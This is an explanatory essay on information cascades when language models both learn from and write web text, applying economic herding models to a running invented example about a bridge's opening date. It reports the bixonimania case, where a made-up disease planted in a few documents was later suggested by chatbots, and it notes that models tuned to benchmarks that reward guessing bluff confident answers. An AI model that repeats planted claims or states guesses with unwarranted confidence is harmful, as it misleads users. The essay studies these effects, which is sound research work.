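# Information cascades when language models both learn from and write the public record

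## How do language models both read and write the public record?

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Much of their training text comes from the public record, meaning the web pages, papers, encyclopedias and news that people and models consult. Since late 2022, people have also used these models to write a good part of that record. A claim that a model made up can therefore come back later to the same model or another and look like evidence.

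Economists study a similar problem among people, called an information cascade, in which each person copies earlier choices without adding anything of their own. It is still unclear whether language models have the same effect when they both learn from the public record and write to it, making wrong claims look better supported than they are.

### From web text to an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. Because each draw is random, the same question can get different answers on different tries, as Druck and Smith (2026) explain in *RAG Collapse*.

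Pretraining sets these probabilities. Developers run the model over a huge collection of text and adjust its internal numbers, the parameters, until text of that kind becomes probable. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, reviewed developers' papers describing their training data and found that many used the same sources, above all Wikipedia, books and Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a nonprofit updates about once a month. After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model's behaviour, often with human ratings of its answers. Later they update it, reusing old data and adding newer web text. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the Korean firm SKT that fits this pattern. Its training data included about 8.2 trillion tokens of web text, code, books and synthetic data (text that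 other models produced for the purpose), and SKT moved the web portion to more recent snapshots.

Many chatbots can also search. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search tool finds documents and adds them to the model's input alongside the user's question. The model uses them to write its answer, and its parameters don't change. RAG gives the model access to recent information and lets the answer link to its sources, but the answer depends on which pages the search finds.

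### Why a false answer reads like a true one

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Plausible falsehoods like these are usually called hallucinations.

Pretraining alone can produce hallucinations, even from text without a single error in it. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing writing with judging. Take a test made half of true statements from the training text and half of random false ones, and count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the model sorts a share err_iiv of the test wrongly, then the share of falsehoods in its own output, err, obeys

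err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements among all the plausible ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which ordinary pretraining keeps small. A good model seldom misjudges spelling because spelling follows patterns, but each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, and the rest of the language offers no clue to which is right. As a rule of thumb, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The bound covers only calibrated models that have had no further training, so it would not apply to a program that answered from a fixed list and otherwise returned "I don't know".

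Testing then rewards guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who tune their models to such scores will tend to get models that bluff with specific answers, such as "September 30" when the evidence supports only "sometime in autumn". If each wrong answer lost nine points, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 90% confident.

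A confident answer, in this sense, is one worded without any sign of doubt, so readers can't tell from the wording that it might be wrong. Pretrained models also reproduce errors in their training text, so if somebody publishes a hallucination, later models trained on that text can repeat it.

### Three routes back into a model

In an invented example, the Tarn Mill footbridge in an English town opened in 1881, and the only online source for the date is a scanned local newspaper. The owner of a travel site asks a chatbot about the bridge, and it replies with a polished sentence about Victorian ironwork that gives the date as 1874. The owner posts the sentence on the site. The wrong date can then re-enter a model through retraining, retrieval, or human authors who repeat it.

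Retraining can pass the mistake to a new model. Four other travel sites copy the page, Common Crawl captures all five, and a developer refreshes its web data for the next model. Training on five pages that give 1874 and one that gives 1881 makes the model more likely to give 1874. The new model has no record that the five pages come from one guess, since a model that answers without searching cannot attribute its answer to any particular training document, as Druck and Smith note. The new model also need not be a later version of the one that made the mistake, because developers draw on overlapping scrapes of the same web. Vu and colleagues therefore expect each update to train a model on its competitors' output as well as its own. The mistake cannot spread this way until the next training run, and a developer's filters may remove the pages first.

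Retrieval needs no training run, so once a search tool has indexed the travel page, a chatbot can find it the same day, repeat 1874 and link to it. The link makes the answer look checked. Models do cite AI-written pages. The Guardian found in tests that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia, an AI-generated encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, on contested topics related to Iran and the Holocaust, according to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*. Druck and Smith ran an AI detector on the pages that ChatGPT cited for about a thousand questions. It classed 38.9% of them as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Most of the questions asked for the best product, place or business of some kind, which is where marketers focus. The June share for the other questions was 27.5%.

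Human authors can also spread the claim. A local historian might ask the chatbot for the date and print 1874 in a guidebook, which an encyclopedia then cites. The date now has a human author and a reference, so it can enter training data or search results with more authority than the travel page had.

Something close to this happened with bixonimania, an eye condition that does not exist. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented it to show her students how text gets into models. Starting in early 2024, her team put out two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed), according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the methods section stated that the whole paper was made up. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific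 American in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that chatbots still began suggesting bixonimania to a user with pink eyelids and long hours at a screen, though only after going through the ordinary explanations. A peer-reviewed paper then cited it as an emerging condition, and she says the models treated it as more real from then on.

She offers no controlled comparison for that last step. Chatbots both train on the web and search it, so the case cannot show whether retraining or retrieval was responsible. The original falsehood also came from a person, whereas the footbridge date came from a model. Still, four documents were enough to start the falsehood spreading, and a peer-reviewed journal article included the claim even though its inventor had labelled it as fiction.

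### How much of the record do models now write?

These routes matter more as models contribute more text. Published estimates of their share vary from 10% to 50%, mainly because some researchers count newly published pages and others count everything online.

The highest figure comes from Graphite, a marketing firm. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), José Luis Paredes and colleagues randomly sampled 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl and averaged the results of three commercial detectors. They found about as many AI-written articles as human-written ones, a ratio that has hardly changed since early 2025. They measured false alarms on articles from before ChatGPT and misses on articles they had generated themselves, but did not test the common case in which a person reworks a model's draft.

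An academic estimate of new text is lower. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled websites from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025, and kept English pages with at least one paragraph of 100 words. Their sample ends almost a year before Graphite's and includes every kind of page, whereas Graphite's includes only articles and listicles.

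*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful study of the whole stock of web pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues scored 5.1 million Common Crawl pages from 2019 to 2026 and used the pages from before 2022, which should contain almost no AI text, to measure their detectors' false alarm rates. Their main detector's rate was 4.5% on English-only pages and 28.5% on pages that mix English with another language, so an uncorrected count would have been badly wrong. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center essay, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the same open detector on 490,000 English pages without correcting for false alarms.

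| Study | What it counts | AI share | Detector error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 49.9% | Under 2% false alarms; under 2% misses on average |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | About 35% | None on texts over 50 words, in a small test |
| Visokay and colleagues | All crawlable pages, August 2026 | About 24%; 32.8% of English-only pages | Estimated and corrected for |
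| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% | About 1% false alarms; no correction |

The two estimates for the English stock, 32.8% and 10%, differ more than threefold. If the detector misses slightly more than a quarter of AI text, as Visokay and colleagues estimate for English, correcting Pew's figure raises it only to about 13%. The rest of the gap probably comes from where each team set the detector's cut-off and which pages it kept, since Visokay and colleagues dropped those with fewer than 500 characters of main text. A fair estimate is between an eighth and a third. The studies agree more closely on recent pages. Pew also finds 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's launch, although only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology.

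AI text is also more common on less-linked sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it accounts for 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites, 11.6% on the most-linked ones, and about 6% on American government and university domains. This distribution may limit how many people and models encounter AI text, but the evidence conflicts. Graphite reports that AI-written articles mostly don't appear in Google and ChatGPT, while two of its researchers, Druck and Smith, later found that roughly 40% of ChatGPT's citations were AI-written.

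Detectors respond to wording, so none of these numbers is a count of claims. Detectors classify an accurate article that a model merely polished as AI-written, and they classify the historian's guidebook as human-written because the sentence with the wrong date is in her own prose.

### Less variety, more error, more confidence

This loop can have three different outcomes, which people who worry about it often confuse. In the footbridge case, variety falls if every page about the bridge tells the same story in the same phrases, whether or not the story is right. Error rises if more pages give the wrong year, 1874. Confidence in the error rises if readers become surer of 1874, or models assign it a higher probability, because so many pages agree.

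Researchers use "collapse" to mean different things. "Model collapse" usually means that models trained repeatedly on model output lose rare content first and accuracy later, so the term covers two of the outcomes. Druck and Smith use "collapse" when answers all become the same, whether true or false. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) call any drift away from human text "distribution shift" and use "collapse" only for harmful drift, such as a loss of quality or diversity.

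Dolezal and colleagues measured variety and error separately. In months with more AI text, websites were more similar in meaning (a correlation of 0.47), and AI-written sites were 33% more similar to one another than other sites were. To measure error, they had a model extract factual claims from the sites and paid people to check them. The share of refuted claims did not rise with AI text (a correlation of −0.19, indistinguishable from zero). This is weak evidence that AI text doesn't increase error, because fifty checkers with five articles each can cover at most 250 articles, or seven or eight for each month of the study, and only a large change would show up in so few.

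Confidence can grow while the number of errors stays the same. Suppose that a page about local history is right 60% of the time, and that 1874 and 1881 looked equally likely beforehand. If five pages arrived at 1874 independently, the odds in favor of that date would be 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6 to 1, which justifies 88% confidence. If all five copied one chatbot answer, they provide only as much evidence as one page, which justifies 60%. Treating them as five independent sources is double counting, which readers cannot avoid if they can't see where the pages got the date. Models may be prone to a similar error. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 in which models judged whether a conclusion followed from a premise by whether the conclusion appeared in their training text, when they should have used the premise.

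Lost variety and added error can both increase unfounded confidence in a wrong claim, because they leave fewer pages that dispute it and more false pages that support it. The main question is under what conditions this confidence grows, with the claim gaining apparent support each time a model reads it and writes it back into the record.

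## What is an information cascade, and why can it settle on a wrong answer?

How much support a repeated claim has depends on what each person who repeated it knew. Two economics papers independently modeled this for people who choose one after another and can see the choices before theirs: *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992). In both models, everyone reasons correctly and the group still often settles on the wrong answer.

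People in these models can have private signals, which are evidence that others cannot see directly, and social information, which is whatever they can infer from other people's choices. An information cascade begins when the social information outweighs any private signal that the next person could have. That person's best choice is then the same whatever their own evidence, so later people learn nothing new from it. Herding is a broader term for many people converging on the same choice, with or without a cascade. For example, drivers all keep to one side of the road to avoid collisions, even if they learn nothing from each other. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, nobody gains by matching the others or suffers for standing out, so any conformity comes from people learning from one another.

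### Three writers and two dates

Take the Tarn Mill footbridge again, which opened in 1881. Suppose local writers publish its opening date one after another, choosing between 1874 and 1881, which look equally likely at the start. Each writer has found a different old document that gives the right year with probability p, say 70%, and the documents err independently. Each writer can see the dates earlier writers printed but not their documents, and wants only to print the right year. In the 1992 paper, people decide whether to adopt or reject some behaviour, but the arithmetic is the same.

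Ann goes first. She has only her own document, so she prints the year in it, and everyone who reads her answer can work out which year her document gave.

Bob therefore knows about two documents, Ann's and his own. If they agree, he prints that year. If they disagree, they cancel out because they are equally reliable, so he tosses a fair coin.

If Ann and Bob printed different years, their documents must have disagreed. The two documents cancel, so Carol follows her own, just as Ann did. But suppose both printed 1874 and Carol's document gives 1881. Ann's document certainly gave 1874. Bob's probably did too, though it may have given 1881 and the coin toss led him to print 1874. Carol's document cancels Ann's, which leaves Bob's choice as slight evidence for 1874.

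Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how slight. After Ann has printed 1874, Bob prints it too with probability p + (1 − p)/2 if 1874 is right, and with probability (1 − p) + p/2 if it is wrong. For p = 0.7 these are 85% and 65%. Multiplying the evidence from Ann's choice, Bob's choice and Carol's own document gives

odds for 1874 = p/(1 − p) × (1 + p)/(2 − p) × (1 − p)/p = (1 + p)/(2 − p)

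That is a probability of (1 + p)/3, or 57% when p = 0.7. It is above one half whenever a document is more likely to be right than wrong, so Carol prints 1874 against her own evidence. She would also have printed 1874 if her document had given that date, so she is in a cascade.

Dan comes next and knows that Carol would have printed 1874 in any case. He learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem that she did, so he prints 1874 too, and so does everyone after him. A hundred guidebooks can then agree on the date even though their agreement reflects at most two documents. A reader who understood this would be about 75% sure of 1874 after two guidebooks and no surer after a hundred, because the later guidebooks add no separate evidence.

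### How often the queue is wrong

The writers do not know the true year, but an outsider who does can calculate how often they will miss it. After the first two writers there are three possibilities:

- Both print the right year, and a correct cascade starts. Ann's document must be right, and Bob's must be right too or the coin must favour her year. The probability is p × [p + (1 − p)/2] = p(1 + p)/2.
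- Both print the wrong year, and a wrong cascade starts. By the same steps, the probability is (1 − p) × [(1 − p) + p/2] = (1 − p)(2 − p)/2.
- They print different years, and no cascade starts. One document must be right and the other wrong, and Bob's coin must favour his own. The probability is 2p(1 − p) × 1/2 = p(1 − p).

With p = 0.7, the chances are 0.595 for a correct cascade, 0.195 for a wrong one and 0.21 for none. If there is none, Carol and Dan stand where Ann and Bob stood, with the same chances again. The probability that a cascade has still not started is 4.4% after four writers and about 0.04% after ten. In the long run the undecided cases split in the same ratio as the others, so the share of correct cascades is 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%. The remaining 25% are wrong. For any p, Bikhchandani and colleagues give the long-run chance of a correct cascade as

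p(1 + p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

A cascade starts almost as quickly with poor evidence as with good evidence. If the documents point to the right answer only slightly more often than a coin toss would, a cascade starts within the first two writers about three times in four, and the chance that none has started after ten writers is below 0.1%. With documents this poor, the writers agree on the wrong answer nearly half the time.

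The order of the evidence alone can decide the result. If the first two documents give 1881 and the next two give 1874, everyone prints 1881, but if the order is reversed, everyone prints 1874.

A slightly better-informed first writer can also make the group worse off. Suppose that Ann's document is 71% reliable, everyone else's is 70% reliable, and everyone knows this. When Bob disagrees with Ann, he no longer tosses a coin. He copies her because her evidence is slightly better, and so do all the others. The group now relies on one document and is right 71% of the time, down from 75%. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, mentions a precaution against this. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges could not simply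 follow their elders.

### If everyone could see the evidence

Suppose now that each writer publishes the document along with the date. Carol sees Ann's and Bob's documents, adds her own and goes with the majority, which is right 78.4% of the time. That is already better than writers who publish only the date can do, however long the queue. The twenty-first writer, counting twenty-one documents, is right about 97% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the queue grows. Herding occurs in both cases, since the writers eventually all print the same year, but when they publish their documents, that year is almost surely the right one.

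| Reliability of each document | Long run, documents hidden: correct | Long run, documents hidden: wrong | Three visible documents: majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63.2% | 36.8% | 64.8% |
| 70% | 75.3% | 24.7% | 78.4% |
| 80% | 85.7% | 14.3% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 94.0% | 6.0% | 97.2% |

In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues measure the loss by the share of the possible improvement over working alone that the group achieves. A writer who ignores everyone else is right 70% of the time, and one who could see every document would eventually be right 100% of the time. Seeing only the printed dates raises accuracy to 75.3%, which is about 18% of the possible gain. This share is close to zero when the documents are very poor and approaches one half, without reaching it, as they become nearly perfect.

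None of this requires anyone to be lazy or foolish. When Carol's document gives 1881 and the two dates before her are 1874, copying gives her a 57% chance of being right, and following her document gives her 43%. If she followed it anyway, and readers knew that she had, every later writer would have one more piece of evidence. Carol would bear the cost and other people would get the benefit, so she copies. Economists call a side effect of this kind an externality. The evidence needed for the right answer exists, spread across the writers' desks, but each of them has a good reason not to reveal it. (A bare date is also a very crude message, and a writer who could state her doubts would reveal more.)

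### Banerjee's version

Banerjee illustrates the same externality with two neighbouring restaurants. A hundred people arrive one at a time, all knowing that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each has also received one equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person's tip cancels the first person's, so she relies on the 51% and also goes to A. She would have gone there with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and goes to A for the same reason. All hundred eat at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better. If everyone had known that the second person would always follow her own tip, the third would have had two tips for B against one for A, and everyone from then on would have gone to B.

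His formal model has many more than two options, since people can choose any point on a line from 0 to 1. Only one point is right, and choosing any other brings no reward, however close it is. Some people have a signal and some have none, and others cannot tell who has one. A signal gives the right point with a fixed probability and otherwise gives a random one. People without a signal copy an earlier person who seems to have had one. The first two people follow any signal they have, but the third abandons hers if the first two chose the same point, because the first must have had a signal and the second's agreement adds a little support.

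A continuous range of options usually prevents cascades, because each small change in a person's evidence slightly shifts their choice, and others can see that shift. The 2021 survey explains that cascades still occur in Banerjee's model because a near miss is worthless, so nobody gains by moving slightly away from a choice that might be exactly right. Historical dates are closer to this model than to a choice between two years, since there are many wrong years and a guidebook that is off by one year is still wrong.

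However many people take part, there is some minimum chance that none of them ever finds the right point, and this chance can be arbitrarily close to 1 if signals are unreliable enough. If people chose without seeing each other's choices, a large enough group would almost surely include someone who found it. Banerjee shows that people who don't yet know their place in the queue might therefore all agree to keep the first few from seeing one another's choices.

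He reasons that a person whose signal matches an earlier choice can be certain that the choice is right, because two random errors never land on the same point. That assumption would be unsafe for the public record, because writers who had all asked the same chatbot could easily share an error.

### Do people behave like this?

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with two urns. They picked one urn without telling participants which, and gave each person a private draw from it. The participants then announced in turn which urn they thought it was, and earned money if they were right. When the first announcements agreed, later participants had the best chance of being right if they followed them, whatever their own draw, and in most such rounds they did. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment, added variants,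 including one that rewarded participants for conforming, and also observed substantial cascades.

In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 experiments to see who failed to copy others and when. He estimated which choice would have paid best in each situation, based on how the other players actually behaved rather than how the theory expects them to. When the best choice was to follow others against their own signal, players failed to do so in most cases. The average player went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although any odds above 1 to 1 would have justified it.

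Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a flaw in this calculation. Participants knew exactly how reliable their signals were, but Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability from how often signals were right in the data, and such estimates can be far off in small samples. In four of the experimental set-ups, the estimates implied that the first player should contradict their own signal, which cannot be right because the first player has nobody to follow. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true reliabilities, on a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. They found that players followed others 60% of the time when doing so was best, compared with 44% in the original analysis. The average player switched once the chance that their own signal was wrong reached 61%, rather than the 68% originally estimated.

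These corrected figures are the better guide because they are based on what people had been told. They still show a bias towards one's own evidence, but it reduced earnings only a little. Players earned 87% of what they could have where they should have followed others, and 93% where they should have followed their own signal. In a later experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same team found almost no such bias.

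In the footbridge example, Carol would have been 57% sure that her own document was wrong. The average participant goes against their own evidence only at 61%, so a typical participant in her place would have printed 1881. Such stubbornness makes a person less likely to be right but can help everyone later in the queue. If Bob and those in his position always followed their own documents in a tie, and everyone knew it, two matching dates would always mean two matching documents. The long-run chance of a correct cascade would then rise from 75% to 84%. The standard model may therefore overstate how early people stop adding evidence, at least when everyone's evidence is equally good.

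People with much better evidence than the crowd make the opposite mistake and give their own evidence too little weight. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) had seven players guess in public, one after another, using signals that were right 67% of the time. Eight others watched and then guessed in private, using signals that were right 57%, 67% or 86% of the time. The public guesses never contained more evidence than about two of the 67% signals, which is weaker than a single 86% signal, so players with an 86% signal should always have followed it. Yet when the public guesses against their signal outnumbered those in favour by four or more, the average player with an 86% signal went with the crowd. These players would have earned more without seeing anyone else's guess. Players with 57% signals gave their own evidence too much weight, as in the earlier experiments.

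March and Ziegelmeyer ran three more experiments to find out why. In one, the private players saw the public players' signals directly, and 14% of them copied too much. In another, they saw only other people's guesses, and 34% did. In the third, they knew the guesses came from computer players programmed to reason perfectly, and 44% did. A perfect reasoner in a cascade ignores its own signal, so its guess adds no new evidence, but many participants still treated each additional guess as evidence of the guesser's private signal.

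## When does learning from others recover the truth?

The footbridge writers could print only one of two dates, and none had a document more than 70% reliable. If either assumption changes enough, a long line of careful writers will almost surely find the right date. Economists call this complete learning, meaning that the public belief, the probability an outsider would calculate from the printed record alone, approaches 100% for the true answer.

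### Statements that reveal beliefs

Suppose each writer prints a probability, such as "70% likely to be 1874", instead of a bare date. Lee analysed choices of this kind in *On the convergence of informational cascades* (1993), and *On the role of responsiveness in rational herds* (Ali, 2018) sets out the standard example. The true state ω is 0 or 1, each person picks a number a between 0 and 1, and the payoff is −(a − ω)². The best choice of a is the person's probability that ω = 1, so later people can work out the signal behind each number. Seeing everyone's choices is then as informative as seeing everyone's signals, and enough weak signals together reveal the truth.

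Ali calls a decision responsive if every change in a person's belief changes their best choice. He proves that learning is complete whenever this holds, however weak the signals are. A continuous range of options does not guarantee complete learning. *Informational Cascades with Continuous Action Spaces* (Huck and Oechssler, 1997) gives a counterexample in which people choose any point on a circle and do better the closer they get to an unknown target. Each person receives one of two signals, each suggesting that the target lies in a different arc. The best choice is always the midpoint of one of the arcs, so cascades start much as they would with two options.

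Learning also stops if people round off their beliefs only when they are nearly certain. Suppose the footbridge writers state their probabilities faithfully until they are 90% sure, then print the year without qualification. Once 1874 is four documents ahead, a writer whose own document gives 1881 is still 93% sure of 1874 and prints it without qualification, as would a writer whose document gives 1874. Later writers therefore learn nothing more, and the group is wrong 3.3% of the time. If writers drop the qualification at 70%, a lead of two documents is enough to stop learning, and the group is wrong 15.5% of the time.

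### Evidence strong enough to break a consensus

*Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) limits people to a finite set of choices and varies how strong their private signals can be. Signals are bounded if there is a limit, short of certainty, to how sure any one person's evidence can make them. They are unbounded if a person's evidence has some chance of exceeding any level of confidence short of certainty, in favor of either answer. With two possible answers, learning is complete if signals are unbounded and incomplete if they are bounded.

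The proof starts from the fact that a careful reader's belief tomorrow equals, on average, their belief today, because a reader who expects to become surer of 1874 should be surer already. A probability that moves this way must eventually settle, and it can settle only where the next person's choice adds no information. With bounded signals, this happens before the belief reaches certainty. If every document is 70% reliable, for example, a public belief above 70% outweighs any single document against it. With unbounded signals, there is always a chance that someone has strong enough evidence to print the other date, so each choice still adds some information and the belief can settle only at certainty. It almost never settles on the wrong date, because if 1881 is right, the average odds on 1874 stay constant, which would be impossible if those odds had a real chance of growing without limit.

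A few excellent documents don't guarantee that the group will learn the truth. If the best document anyone could find were 99.9% reliable, the group could still stop learning, though it would have to be much more confident first. Even when signals are unbounded, learning can be very slow. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that if very strong signals are rare enough, the average wait for the first correct choice is infinite, and that no data could distinguish extremely rare strong signals from none at all.

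Smith and Sørensen also allow people's preferences to differ. Beliefs can then settle where the record is not decisive for anyone, and each type of person keeps splitting between two choices forever. Having more than two possible answers complicates matters further. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (Kartik, Lee and colleagues, 2024) replaces the simple rule with a condition that depends on people's preferences and information together.

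### When checking costs something

So far the writers have received their documents for free. The group would do worse if each writer had to pay even a small fee to see a document. Once Ann has printed 1874, even a document that gives 1881 would only leave Bob with even odds between the two dates. Seeing a document can't improve his choice, so he has no reason to pay. Nobody after him pays either, so everyone repeats Ann's date, which is right 70% of the time.

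*Herding with costly information* (Ali, 2018) gives the general result, which follows from the principle that people pay for information only if it could change what they do. If choices are responsive, meaning that any evidence can at least adjust them, learning is complete exactly when, for any cost above zero, there is always some chance that the next person can get informative evidence for less. If people make the same choice when nearly certain as when fully certain, this low-cost evidence must also be strong enough to overturn the consensus, however confident people have become in it.

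A fixed minimum cost prevents complete learning in both cases. Suppose printing the right date is worth £100 to a writer and the cheapest visit to the archive costs £5. Once the public belief in one date passes 95%, a visit is worth less than £5, so nobody goes, even if the archive holds conclusive proof. Asking earlier writers for their reasons doesn't solve the problem if asking also costs something. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that at some point people do better to copy the last person without asking, so wrong cascades remain possible.

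### Counting copies as witnesses

These results all assume that readers know how everyone before them reasoned. Under that assumption, confident errors must be rare, because readers who are 99% sure are right 99% of the time. Eyster and Rabin (2010) point out in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* that if such readers settle on the wrong restaurant 40% of the time, their average confidence cannot exceed 60%.

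Readers who double count have no such protection. Suppose ten guidebooks print 1874. A reader who treats each one as reporting a separate document that is 70% reliable multiplies the odds by 7/3 ten times, reaching about 4,800 to 1, or 99.98% confidence. If the first two guidebooks started a cascade, all ten together justify only about 75% confidence.

Eyster and Rabin study people who make this mistake at every step. Each person realises that earlier people had evidence, but forgets that those people also learned from one another. The mistake does harm even when everyone states an exact probability, the case where careful readers always learn the truth. In the example below, six writers each print their probability for 1874. Two of their documents give 1874 and four give 1881.

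| Writer | Document gives | Careful writer's probability for 1874 | Naive writer's probability for 1874 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1874 | 70% | 70% |
| Bob | 1881 | 50% | 50% |
| Carol | 1874 | 70% | 84% |
| Dan | 1881 | 50% | 84% |
| Eve | 1881 | 30% | 97% |
| Frank | 1881 | 16% | 99.9% |

Bob's 50% already includes Ann's document, but Carol counts Ann's document once from Ann and again from Bob. Dan counts it four times. In general, writer t starts from the log-odds

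P_t = Σ 2^(t−1−τ) · ln(S_τ/(1 − S_τ)), summed over all earlier writers τ

where S_τ is the probability that writer τ's own document would justify by itself. The tenth writer counts Ann's document 256 times, Bob's 128 times and the ninth writer's once. If all documents are equally reliable, Ann's outweighs all the later ones before the tenth writer put together. The group almost surely becomes certain of whatever year her document gave, and 30% of the time that year is wrong.

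In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, where some signals are much stronger than others, 11% of groups became fully confident in the wrong answer. They also consider three people who take turns forever and receive new evidence at each turn. Each would eventually learn the truth alone, but if they are naive and watch each other, they can all become certain of a falsehood. On average, watching each other therefore leaves them worse off.

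In *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"*, Sánchez Peña (2026) found a gap in Eyster and Rabin's proof that naive beliefs always end in certainty. The proof divides the log-odds by a number that doubles with each writer, and works only if the result approaches a nonzero limit. Eyster and Rabin had shown only that the result is nonzero at every late step, but a sequence of nonzero numbers can still approach zero. Sánchez Peña repaired the proof, so its conclusion still holds.

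*Extensive imitation is irrational and harmful* (Eyster and Rabin, 2014) shows that in most natural arrangements, careful readers must count some sources negatively to avoid double counting, so scepticism alone is not enough. If Bob and Carol have each read Ann but not each other, Dan should add Bob's log-odds to Carol's and then subtract Ann's, because both totals include hers. *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker) tested an easier problem in the laboratory. Participants took turns estimating the sum of everyone's signals so far, so they only had to add their own signal to the previous person's estimate. Three quarters did so, and the other quarter neglected the overlap. Most people can evidently avoid double counting when the order is clear and the last entry includes all the earlier information, but web pages are seldom arranged that way.

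### Misjudging how much copying there is

Most readers probably know that some pages are copies, but not how many. As Bohren explains, a reader has to separate the new information in each choice from the redundant part. In her 2016 model, some people see earlier choices and others act only on their own evidence, and nobody can tell which is which. Those who act only on their own evidence keep adding independent reports, so readers who know the size of this group eventually learn the truth.

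Bikhchandani and colleagues summarise how misjudging the share of copiers affects learning. If readers are roughly right about the share, they still learn the truth. If they greatly underestimate it, they can become certain of the wrong answer. If they greatly overestimate it, their beliefs never settle, because they dismiss agreement as copying and give too much weight to every dissenter.

In the footbridge example, suppose that 60% of writers copy the prevailing date and 40% print the date in their own documents, which are right 70% of the time. If the prevailing date, 1874, is wrong, it still appears on 72% of pages. Readers who know the share of copiers multiply the odds for 1874 by only 1.22 for each page that agrees but divide them by 2.33 for each page that gives 1881, which is enough to bring them back to the truth. Readers who misjudge the share also recover if their estimate is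 between about 42% and 75%. If their estimate is lower, a wrong consensus can grow stronger as pages accumulate, and if it is higher, even a correct consensus keeps breaking down.

Readers who assume that nobody copies follow the majority, so they go wrong at a much lower share of copiers. A wrong date keeps its majority once copiers exceed two sevenths of all writers, or about 29%. These thresholds depend on the 70% reliability of the documents, and estimates of how much web text is AI-written don't measure the share of copiers.

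Other biases can also keep people from learning the truth. In a later model by Bohren and Hauser, which Bikhchandani and colleagues also review, people who overreact to their own evidence can switch between answers forever, and people who underreact to it can settle on the wrong one.

### From guidebooks to web pages

Prose should probably work better than bare dates, because a writer can say "probably 1874, going by an undated postcard", which shows how sure she is and why. If every page did this, and readers could see which pages drew on which others, weak evidence would add up as it does in Lee's example.

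In practice, much of the information about a claim's evidence, certainty and source is lost. A guidebook may print the date but leave out the postcard that supports it. Language models can be worse, since those tuned to tests that reward confident guessing tend to word a 55% guess and a 95% guess the same way. People also copy claims without their sources. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that people often leave out the reasons for their choices, especially reasons they got from someone else. They show that wrong cascades can last forever even when some private evidence is passed on.

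Writers risk spreading confident errors more by omitting their sources than by omitting their doubts. When they omit their doubts, evidence stops accumulating, but careful readers who understand this will stay at about 75% for 1874. When they omit their sources, readers can mistake ten copies for ten independent sources and reach 99.98%. All six naive writers in the table stated their exact degree of doubt, so hedged wording offers little protection on its own.

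### Does a language model have private signals?

One could object that cascade theory does not apply to language models, because people in a cascade stop using their own evidence, whereas a model trained on public text has none and simply copies the text.

A language model that answers only from text everyone can read has, by definition, no private signal, but it can still do harm. Banerjee's model includes people without a signal who copy others, and the copiers in Bohren's model add no new information either. They mislead readers because their choices look like independent reports. A language model that hallucinates a date may do more harm than a copier, because it adds a new claim to the record with no evidence behind it.

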